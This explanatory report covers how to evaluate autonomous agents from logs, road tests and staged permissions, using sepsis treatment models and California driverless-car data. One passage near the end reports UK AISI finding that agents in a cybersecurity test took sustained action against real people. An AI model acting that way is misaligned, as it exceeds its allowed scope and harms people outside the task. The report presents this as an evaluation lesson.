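A hidden confounder can bias an estimate of an agent's outcomes, as well as prevent the agent from imitating people correctly. Suppose half of the earlier 1,000 patients, who looked alike in the records, were severely ill, which the clinicians could tell at the bedside but did not record. The drug has no effect, and 40% of the severely ill and 10% of the others die with or without it. If clinicians give the drug to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others, the log will contain the figures given earlier, with 170 deaths among 500 treated patients and 80 among 500 untreated. Importance sampling then estimates a death rate of 16% if nobody gets the drug and 34% if everybody does, but the true rate is 25% in both cases. The effective sample size is 500 and the weights average 1, so neither check reveals the error, and more records would only reduce the variance around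 the wrong estimate. A doubly robust estimate is also wrong, because its outcome model and its weights both come from the same incomplete records.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes a source of this problem. Clinicians withdraw vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and the data don't label which is which. Ren and Liao compared two models on MIMIC-III, then raised the recorded level of lactate, which rises as shock worsens, and kept everything else fixed.

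| Model | Error in matching clinicians' doses | Value from fitted Q evaluation | Treatment as lactate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDT, which sees past treatment | 0.0098 | 65.3 | Falls by about 15%, then partly recovers |
| HCT-RL, which does not | 0.0742 | 63.4 | Rises by about 10% |

The model that gave less treatment as shock worsened had both better agreement and a better estimated outcome, though the estimated values differed by only about 3%. Still, fitted Q evaluation did not reveal that this response runs against treatment guidelines. The explanation is less certain than the result. Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care, so they could not test directly whether it caused the pattern, and changing lactate alone may produce combinations of values that no real patient could have.

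Gaps in the treatment record can also change a conclusion. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, using an organ-failure score on which lower is better. A standard estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping intervals. On the same log, an estimator that allowed for hidden actions gave 62.1 and 68.6, and the intervals no longer overlapped.

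#### Clinical evidence in 2025 and 2026

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest recent study based on patient records. It derived a rule for when to add a second drug, vasopressin, from 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

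However, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. When both the rule and the clinicians' decisions led to the drug being started, the hour matched only 14% of the time. The mortality result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by about 46%. How ill a patient looks to an experienced doctor could plausibly have that large an effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed before the rule is used at the bedside.

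On average, the AI Clinician advised giving less fluid and more vasopressor, and one large trial tested a similar approach. *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, an announcement from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, reports that patients who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors had similar 90-day survival to those who received more fluid first, but were less likely to develop fluid on the lungs (0.6% against 5.0%). The trial doesn't refute the AI Clinician, because it compared two general strategies rather than the system's recommendations for individual patients. But it suggests that shifting treatment in that direction is not enough by itself to produce a large gain in survival.

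The AI Clinician has also moved towards prospective testing. According to a trial description on Syfrah, the first study ran it in shadow mode, showing batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians, and the second runs it in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants for the second study, including the doctors who evaluate the system. A study of this size can reveal unsafe or unusable recommendations but is far too small to measure an effect on mortality.

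*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still includes agreement with clinicians among its measures, on the grounds that researchers can't test a policy on live patients. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, says that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true and that most such results should be used to generate hypotheses, not prescriptions, which is the right way to read the sepsis evidence so far.

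### What to report, and when to give no estimate

An evaluator should choose the limits in the last column before seeing the estimate, because it is easy to accept a weak diagnostic once the estimate looks good.

| Report | What it can reveal | Give no estimate if |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size and the largest weights | Whether a few records determine the answer | There are too few effective records to rule out the harm rate that matters; 25 without harm still allow 11% |
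| Average weight, and how the human's probabilities were obtained | Trips the log cannot represent | The average is well below 1, or nobody can estimate the probabilities credibly |
| The agent's choices with few or no recorded examples, listed by severity | Gaps in coverage | Any of them could cause serious harm |
| Length and difficulty of the matching records compared with the rest | Whether the estimate describes only easy cases | Hard cases are almost absent |
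| Results from at least two methods with different assumptions | Dependence on a model or on the weights | They disagree about whether the agent is better than the human |
| Results for "never act" and "act at random" | Bias in the method | An obviously bad policy does as well as the agent |
| Results with other time steps, state definitions and measures of harm | Dependence on arbitrary choices | A reasonable change reverses the conclusion |
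| Information people used but did not record, and how strong its effect would have to be | Hidden confounding | A plausible effect would reverse the conclusion |

The last row requires people who know the work, because no calculation on the log can show that it contains every relevant cause.

Refusing to give an estimate means that the log can't show whether the agent is dangerous. Sometimes the evaluator can instead assess a combined policy, in which the agent hands control to a person wherever the log has too few examples of the agent's preferred action. This policy stays closer to recorded practice, so the log may contain enough data to estimate its outcomes.

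## Reading disengagement and road-test records

Logs of human decisions contain little about situations that only the agent would create, so a developer eventually has to test the agent on real roads. These tests produce three kinds of record, which differ in who controls the car.

| Record | Who controls the car | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A person, throughout | How often the agent would have acted differently in live traffic | What the agent's actions would have led to |
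| Supervised driving | The agent, until a person takes over | Which situations the agent reaches, and where people step in | What would have happened without the takeover |
| Driverless operation | The agent, sometimes with remote help | Real crashes, injuries and blocked roads | Rates of very rare events, and safety in other places or with other software |

In shadow mode, the agent's choices never reach the controls, so comparing them with the driver's measures only agreement on new data and has the same limits as any open-loop test. At ten decisions a second, the agent in the running example would disagree with the driver 360 times in an hour of driving, and testers could not observe what any of those choices would have caused.

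Shadow mode can show whether the software processes sensor data fast enough on the car's own computer and whether it copes with roadworks that appeared last week. A large fleet can also find rare situations faster than a few test cars. However, the agent never controls the car in shadow mode, so the only crashes recorded are those that happen while a human drives. The developer can check whether the agent would have braked sooner in those crashes, but even if the agent might have avoided 30 of them, the developer still wouldn't know how many new crashes it would cause.

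In supervised driving, the agent's actions determine what it observes next until the test driver takes over. Because the driver can intervene, the crash record describes the car and driver together. If the driver catches nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise cause a crash, the pair crashes a tenth as often as the car would alone. Like DAgger's labels, takeovers show what a person does in situations the agent reached, but only those where the driver was worried enough to act.

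Driverless operation shows the harm the agent does, although people may still be helping it remotely. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, allows a remote assistant to give a stuck car advice or a new goal, and a remote driver to steer and brake it. An evaluator should therefore ask how often a driverless fleet needs help.

### What California counted as a disengagement

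California is the best-known source of supervised driving records because it required companies testing autonomous cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. In a driverless car, a deactivation also counted if somebody's safety required it.

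Each report gave the location, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger ended autonomous mode. It also listed each car's monthly mileage.

In the last annual figures, which cover December 2024 to November 2025, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Of these, 4.192 million were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV warns in its announcement that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

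### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Using miles driven per disengagement as a safety score can rank two companies in the wrong order, as this invented example shows.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Takeovers | 100 | 10 |
| Miles per takeover | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 2 | 8 |
| Miles per prevented crash | 50,000 | 12,500 |

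Company B appears ten times better, but its car would crash four times as often without a driver. Nobody can observe the figures in the last two rows, because each takeover hides whether the car would have crashed.

The difference in takeovers could come entirely from the drivers' instructions. Company A might tell its drivers to intervene at the first doubt, and Company B might tell them to wait. The legal definition allowed either instruction, since someone had to judge whether safe operation required a takeover. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the old rule's wording was narrower. If even the regulator's description differs from its rule, two companies could easily have counted differently.

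Publishing disengagement rates also gives companies a reason to lower them without improving the car. They can test on easier roads, because a mile on an empty motorway counts as much as a mile past a school at closing time. They can also ask drivers to wait longer before intervening, which lowers the rate but makes the test more dangerous.

The reports left out much of the driving because companies did not have to include miles on private roads, in other states, in simulation or under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. According to the California State Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Once a company's cars were good enough for deployment, those miles no longer counted, so its published record could get worse even while its service was improving.

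A count also gives every disengagement the same weight. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding discrepancies, which the software could misread as an error in the car's location. That shutdown counts as one disengagement, the same as a takeover in which the driver gently steers around a parked van.

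### Simulating what the driver prevented

Road-test records don't show what would have happened if a person hadn't taken over from the car, but the developer can simulate what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) cites a 2015 report describing this method from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo.

This kind of closed-loop simulation starts from the recorded positions and speeds at the moment of the takeover and continues as if nobody had intervened. If the simulated car touches something, the developer can estimate the impact speed and the likely injuries.

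Small errors in simulating what would have happened without a takeover can change the result. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres a second when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and the driver takes over. If the software would have braked at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car would have travelled 6 metres before braking and 12 metres while braking, stopping 2 metres short of the pedestrian. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, it would have needed 20.4 metres to stop and would have hit the pedestrian at about 2 metres a second. If the true delay was 0.7 seconds, a simulation that underestimates it by 0.2 seconds would show a near miss instead of a collision.

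The behaviour of other people is harder to reconstruct. The recording shows how they responded to a car that a human was braking, and they might have done something else if the car had kept going. The developer has to assume a response, either by replaying the recorded traffic or by simulating traffic that reacts, and both have the faults already described. The method also assumes that drivers took over whenever there was danger. If the driver and the car both missed a hazard, there is no takeover to simulate.

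A developer can test the simulator by running it from moments when nobody took over, since the real outcome is known. Simulating each takeover with a range of delays and human responses is also better than simulating it once. If 3 of 100 simulated takeovers end in contact under the expected assumptions and 15 do under slightly worse ones, the developer should report both numbers.

### What the reports were good for

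Disengagement data are most useful for following one company over time. If the company keeps the same routes, driver training and takeover instructions, fewer takeovers per mile probably mean a better car. Even then, small counts are noisy. Suppose takeovers fall 40%, from 20 one year to 12 the next, over equal mileage. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the car had not changed.

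The causes of disengagements can be more useful than the total. A developer whose takeovers cluster at roadworks knows where to collect more data, and a regulator can ask whether the same problem returns after a fix. It also helps to know whether the driver or the car ended autonomous mode. If the total stays at 50 but the number initiated by the car rises from 10 to 40, the car may have become better at detecting its own problems, which matters a great deal once there is no driver to notice them.

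### The rules that replaced them

California ended disengagement reports in new rules approved on 28 April 2026. The DMV said it ended them because they gave little insight into safety and mixed real failures with routine takeovers. The industry also opposed expanding them. The replacements include crash reports, total miles, police notices of traffic violations and three new kinds of event.

| Event | Definition | Useful details in the report |
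|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis, including degraded performance; test drivers' takeovers in response are reportable | Time, place and underlying cause |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Length of the stop; whether it blocked emergency vehicles or rail tracks |
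| Hard braking | The automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | What the car thought it was braking for, including "no recognized object" |

Hard braking is the most objective of the three because sensors can measure it without anyone's judgement. Tracking it also addresses a known problem. The Assembly's paper cites an analysis that found 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions, and says that inappropriate hard braking by cars from the company Cruise led to several. But the speed threshold excludes braking on slower city streets, and a hard stop for a child counts the same as one for a shadow unless someone reads the details.

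Immobilisation reports cover a kind of harm that crash counts leave out. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. But under the new definition, a car that drove off by itself would not count as immobilised, even if it had blocked a junction for ten minutes.

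The system-failure measure has a more serious weakness. Suppose every sensor and computer works normally, but the agent misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver brakes. The old definition covered this, because safe operation required a takeover. Under the new one, a manufacturer could argue that nothing malfunctioned. An agreement score can hide bad decisions by a working system, so omitting them from the record would be a real loss. The rules do close one loophole by requiring manufacturers to report a takeover after a system failure, whatever their simulations predict about the outcome.

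Some of the new reports also cover fleets in commercial service, which the old ones left out. According to the Assembly's paper, only the braking reports are limited to vehicles on a testing permit.

The rules also require manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Manufacturers applying for driverless testing must report the previous year's system failures, crashes and hard braking.

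The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It has to address hardware and software failures, the safety of the intended behaviour, the risks of machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of it, partly because the full set could be enormous. The department may bring in outside experts, and the safety case's value will depend heavily on how hard they question it.

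### What 50,000 miles can show

Suppose an event never happens in 50,000 miles. If it has the same chance p on every mile, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)^50,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.00006, so the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 60 per million miles. For any large number of miles n without an event, the bound is roughly 3/n per mile.

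Kalra and Paddock use the same reasoning to calculate how many clean miles a claim requires:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving one mile without the event. The table compares the bound from 50,000 miles with human rates.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Bound divided by human rate | Clean miles needed to show the human rate or better |
|---|---|---|---|
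| Any crash, including unreported ones | About 8 | 7.5 | 370,000 |
| Crash that a person would typically report to police | 4.0 | 15 | 750,000 |
| Crash with any injury | 3.9 | 15 | 770,000 |
| Crash that deploys an airbag | 1.7 | 35 | 1.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.22 | 270 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 5,500 | 275 million |

The first two rates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate, which is therefore about 4 per million miles. About half of all crashes go unreported, so the human rate for all crashes is roughly twice that. The next three rates are calculated from Waymo's estimates of the crashes its cars avoided, as listed by EVwire. The death rate is the national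 figure for 2013. About 40,000 people now die on US roads each year, so if Americans still drive about 3 trillion miles a year, the rate is nearer 0.013 per million miles and the distance needed is about 225 million miles.

The rates for reportable crashes and injury crashes cannot both describe the same driving, because many reportable crashes injure nobody. Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets, where crashes are probably more frequent per mile than on motorways. Different allowances for unreported injuries could also contribute. Kalra and Paddock's national rates for 2013 are much lower, at 1.9 reported crashes and 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, so a fleet would need 1.6 million and 3.9 million clean miles, respectively, to demonstrate them. Part of the difference is that Kalra and Paddock count each crash once, whereas IIHS counts each vehicle involved, so a two-car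 collision counts twice. The IIHS rate is the right comparison for a fleet that counts every crash involving any of its cars.

A record of 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence about how often a car will have even ordinary crashes. A car with three times the human rate of reportable crashes would average 0.6 of them over that distance, and would have a 55% chance of having none. If a safety driver was present, the record is even weaker evidence of how the car would perform alone.

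The same rates show that crashes are far rarer than the disagreements an agreement score counts. At 4 reportable crashes per million miles, an average person drives 250,000 miles between crashes. At 25 mph and ten decisions a second, that is 360 million decisions. Over that distance, the agent in the running example would disagree with the human 3.6 million times. It could match the human's crash rate only if nearly all of those disagreements were harmless or recoverable.

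Real fleets have crashes, which raises the mileage needed to demonstrate safety. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing with 95% confidence and 80% power that a fleet's rate is 20% lower than that would take 11 billion. They conclude that developers cannot prove safety before release by test-driving alone.

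A safety researcher objected to this framing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025. Developers already know something about a car before they put it on the road, so road testing should be judged by how much it adds to what they could already claim. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a car has ten times the human rate of reportable crashes, and a 90% chance that it matches the human rate. After 50,000 miles without such a crash, the 10% falls to 1.8%. If the evaluator has the same doubt about deaths, 50,000 miles without one leaves the probability at almost exactly 10%. For the worst outcomes, confidence after 50,000 miles therefore rests almost entirely on the earlier evidence, including the safety case.

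### Evidence from driverless fleets

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By March 2026, Waymo's city totals added up to 220.6 million miles without a human driver, and the fleet was adding more than 4 million a week. At that rate, it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that a fleet of 100 cars would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

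The most useful outside check is the IIHS study, published in July 2026, which covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. A direct comparison would have made the cars look worse than they were, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report such damage. The researchers therefore removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred with the automation switched off. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed, but did not count a crash just because someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

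Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Sixty-four of Waymo's 89 crashes happened in driverless operation. The researchers compared these with crashes by human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same places during the same period.

| Comparison | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
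| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall result. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a reduction with a 95% interval of 59% to 75%. Misjudging which crashes to count is a bigger worry, since someone had to decide what a reasonable person would report. But the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 136 of Waymo's driverless crashes to erase the difference.

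Waymo's own figures are similar. Its dashboard shows 82% fewer airbag crashes than its human benchmark over the 220 million miles, and EVwire gives the same reduction for injury crashes. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the reduction is 94%, but the interval is wide, from 82% to 99%, because there were only about 3 such crashes, where people would have had about 48. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. These results are not fully independent, because they cover overlapping driving by the same fleet. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

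The benchmark is the average human driver, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for predicting what happens if driverless cars replace typical trips, but the results do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. Based on the city figures, the size of the advantage also seems to depend on where the cars drive. San Francisco's 35% may predict results in another dense, difficult city better than the overall 68%.

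The evidence also covers only one company, Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate rates because neither company had published its mileage. Waymo's record doesn't show that a different agent is safe, even if that agent has the same agreement score as Waymo's.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether the fleet's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Even if nobody had died in 220.6 million miles, the upper bound on the fleet's rate would be 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above both estimates of the national human rate. The fleet has probably passed 275 million miles since then, but that distance would be enough to show a lower rate only if nobody had died. With one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles, and with two, 578 million.

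Crash counts also omit what a car does after a crash. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The human driver was mostly at fault for the first impact, but the car made a separate, serious mistake when it moved again. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash and paused it before the dragging. An evaluator who relies on a company's account of its own incidents should ask for the complete recording.

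The San Francisco power cut raises a problem for the 3/n rule, which assumes that failures are independent from one mile to the next. Cars running the same software can all fail at once when something unusual happens. Millions of ordinary miles add very little evidence about how the cars would handle a citywide blackout or an earthquake. For such events, the number of separate emergencies in the record matters more than the number of miles.

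### What a software update does to the miles

Accumulated miles are evidence about the software versions that drove them. After an update, they support the new version only as far as it behaves like the old ones. Suppose a small fleet drives 50,000 miles in a year without an event and changes its software every month. Each version then drives about 4,200 miles, so the upper bound on the event rate for the latest version alone is about 72 per 100,000 miles, compared with 6 for the full year's miles.

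A car's old record usually remains partly relevant after an update, because most updates change only part of the software. Many fix a known fault, so the old record may make the new version look worse than it is. Cruise updated its cars to correct their hard braking, and after the power cut Waymo updated its cars to handle dark traffic signals. But a fix in one part of the software can cause a failure in another, and the cause can be as small as Pony.ai's rounding error.

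Under California's rules for driverless testing, a manufacturer must apply for permission and complete 25,000 more supervised miles to add a new area, type of road or vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. New driving software does not trigger these requirements. The DMV proposed requiring manufacturers to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change, but dropped the proposal after companies objected that "material" was unclear. The department can still ask for an updated description, but it has to know there is a reason to ask.

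Large fleets can partly solve the problem by driving more miles. A version that drives 4 million miles a week for six weeks covers 24 million miles. If it had no serious-injury crashes, that would be enough to show a serious-injury crash rate below the human one, though nowhere near enough to show the same for deaths. A developer with a smaller fleet needs to show how the new version differs from the old one by running both on the same recorded and simulated situations, including every past failure. Shadow mode can also find situations in live traffic where the two versions disagree. The old version's miles are still good evidence for situations where the new version behaves the same way, but supervised testing should begin again where it behaves differently.

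## Deciding how much autonomy the evidence supports

The more harm an agent could do, the more evidence is needed before it acts alone. For some jobs, agreement with human choices is enough.

### When agreement is enough

Suppose a town council wants an agent to forward each email sent to its general address to one of six departments. Forwarding one email doesn't affect the next, council staff almost always choose the right department, and next month's emails will be much like last month's. If the agent matches the staff on 99% of recorded emails, the council can let it work alone, because about one email in 100 will go to a department the staff wouldn't have chosen, and each misdirected email wastes a minute of somebody's time.

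Any of these conditions can fail while the score stays at 99%:

- Residents may learn that the word "urgent" gets them a faster reply and start using it in every message, so the agent's decisions change what it receives.
- The score limits only the harm the agent adds to what staff already do. If staff misdirect one email in 20, an agent that copies them will too.
- A flood may bring thousands of messages of a kind that hardly appears in the recordings.
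- One email in 50,000 may report a child in danger, and a day's delay could be disastrous. The council should find another route for such messages before it relies on the average.

The number of recorded decisions matters too. If the agent matched staff on 99 of 100 emails, its true disagreement rate could be as high as 4.7% at the 95% confidence level. If it matched them on 9,900 of 10,000, the upper limit is about 1.2%.

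### A rule for longer tasks

Until the agent first disagrees with the human, both do the same thing, so any added harm must follow that disagreement. This gives a rule that needs only two numbers:

added expected harm per task ≤ D × K

The evaluator decides in advance how much added harm per task is acceptable, and lets the agent act alone if D × K is below that amount. D is the chance that the agent disagrees with the human at least once during a task, and K is the worst harm that can follow. If only the score per decision is available, D is at most Tε, where T is the number of decisions in a task and ε is the disagreement rate per decision. If the recordings contain whole tasks, the share with at least one mismatch is a better estimate of D.

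The rule applies to choices from a fixed set, such as clicks, but not to continuous ones such as steering angles. It also requires new tasks to start in the same kinds of situation as the recorded ones.

The table applies the rule to two jobs for the agent in the running example.

| | Labelling one email | Moving a client's files to a new server and erasing the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement per decision | 99% | 99% |
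| Decisions in the task | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of any disagreement, at most | 1% | 100% |
| Worst harm that can follow | £2 of staff time | £50,000 |
| Limit on added harm per task | 2p | £50,000 |

The second limit is 2.5 million times the first, with a factor of 100 coming from the length of the task and a factor of 25,000 from the severity of the harm. To bring the limit down to 2p through a better score alone, the agent would have to disagree with the human at most once in 250 million decisions, and showing that would take about 750 million matches in a row.

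The £50,000 is a ceiling, not a forecast. The agent might move files perfectly well, but the agreement score can't show that it will.

### Limiting the harm instead of improving the score

Reducing K is often much easier than improving the score. In the next table, the agent and its 99% agreement stay the same, and only its permissions for the client's files change.

| Arrangement | Chance of any disagreement, at most | Worst harm | Limit on added harm |
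|---|---|---|---|
| Full permissions, no backup | 100% | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Full permissions, with a backup the agent can't reach | 100% | £400 to restore the files | £400 |
| No permission to erase anything | 100% | £150 to repeat the copying | £150 |
| No permission to erase, and only ten of the decisions | 10% | £150 | £15 |

A spending limit sets K directly. An agent with a £100 prepaid card and no other way to pay can't lose more than £100. A speed limit has a similar effect for vehicles, because halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. Under its 2026 rules, the California DMV can restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, when public safety requires it.

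Checking an agent's work every ten decisions helps only if the checks reduce the harm from mistakes, because the agent still has just as many chances to make them. Suppose every decision from the first mistake onwards does 1 unit of harm, and a person puts the task back on course at each check. If the chance of a mistake in any ten decisions is at most 0.1, the expected harm between checks is at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. Over 100 decisions, that limits the expected harm to 10 units, compared with 100 without checks. But if the agent can erase the only copy of a file in one step, a check five steps later can't restore it.

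Restoring a system doesn't undo an agent's effects outside it, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long tasks, lists those effects as a separate kind of damage. A backup can bring back a deleted folder, but it can't recall an email or return a payment that someone has already spent.

Something outside the agent's control should enforce the limit. An agent may fail to follow an instruction to spend no more than £100, but a bank applying the same limit will refuse the payment. The evaluator also has to add up the limits across tasks. A thousand copies of an agent with £100 each can lose £100,000 in an afternoon, and they may well fail together because they share the same faults.

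### Five stages of permission

If the rule still gives too high a limit after these changes, the evaluator needs evidence about what the agent does when it acts. Increasing the agent's freedom in stages produces that evidence while the possible harm is still small.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Failure that sends the agent back | What only the next stage can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | A written list of serious errors and a limit on acceptable harm | Serious mismatches, or reliance on a cue that will be missing in use | Situations that the agent's own actions create |
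| Closed-loop simulation | Good results on critical decisions, and sensible responses when testers change one input | Harm above the limit, or failure after a trivial change to the starting conditions | Responses of real people and real systems |
| Supervised action | Harm below the limit in simulation, and a supervisor who can intervene in time | A serious error that the supervisor missed, or many more interventions than the simulation predicted | Results when nobody intervenes |
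| Limited unsupervised action | An acceptable error rate after allowing for missed errors, and an outside limit on the worst harm | An attempt to exceed the limits, or an error rate above a threshold set in advance | Rare events, and changes in how people behave around the agent |
| Wider use | Enough separate tasks to justify a larger possible loss | A new kind of serious failure, or a major change to the agent or its tools | No later stage, so monitoring has to continue |

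California's permits for driverless cars follow a similar order, and developers of general-purpose models use their own version of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxed research, then internal use under close monitoring, then public release. Many working systems are still at an early stage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

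One successful simulated run of a task is weak evidence that the agent can do it reliably. Wang and colleagues ran one of their OpenCUA desktop agents 16 times on the same tasks, with random sampling switched off and starting conditions that differed only in details such as the system date. A single run completed 20.1% of the tasks, but 38.6% were completed in at least one of the 16 runs. An evaluator should therefore repeat each task and report how often the agent fails. The evaluation still needs a wide range of tasks, because repeating one task reveals little about the others.

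A failure should send the agent back to a stage that can reproduce it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026), it paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designed the tests. Part of what the institute had treated as simulation was unsupervised action, so an evaluator should check what an agent can reach before deciding which stage it is in.

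### How much a supervisor's record is worth

In the supervised stage, the evaluator relies on a person to limit harm and to reveal the agent's errors. The agent can do more harm if that person is slow to take over. Lapses in attention also hide errors, because a record with few interventions could come from a good agent or an inattentive supervisor.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, measured what happens after drivers take over from assistance systems that steer and control speed. Their collection has 16,446 clips from 364 drivers. In 2,031 of the takeovers they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five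 seconds before. The car took a median of 2.1 seconds to stop closing or regain its earlier margin, and about a quarter of cases took more than five seconds.

Part of the delay is physical. If a car is 15 metres behind another and gaining at 5 metres a second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. That time keeps falling unless the driver brakes hard enough to reduce the closing speed by more than 5²/15, or about 1.7 metres per second every second, so it is still falling when the driver has just touched the brake.

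These results measure how long a conflict takes to end, not whether drivers were paying attention. The clips include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't. The supervisor's response time belongs in an evaluator's calculation of K. At ten decisions a second, 2.1 seconds is 21 decisions, and a supervisor can't prevent any harm that is complete before then.

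*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people in a driving simulator who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. This complicates staged permission, because a long run without errors builds trust and so may weaken monitoring.

People who supervise software agents usually have more time, but the errors can be harder to notice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking a computer-using agent's log of steps missed small errors with large effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Interviewing supervisors won't fix this, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from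 an initial study of 12 people that users are often unaware of their own lapses.

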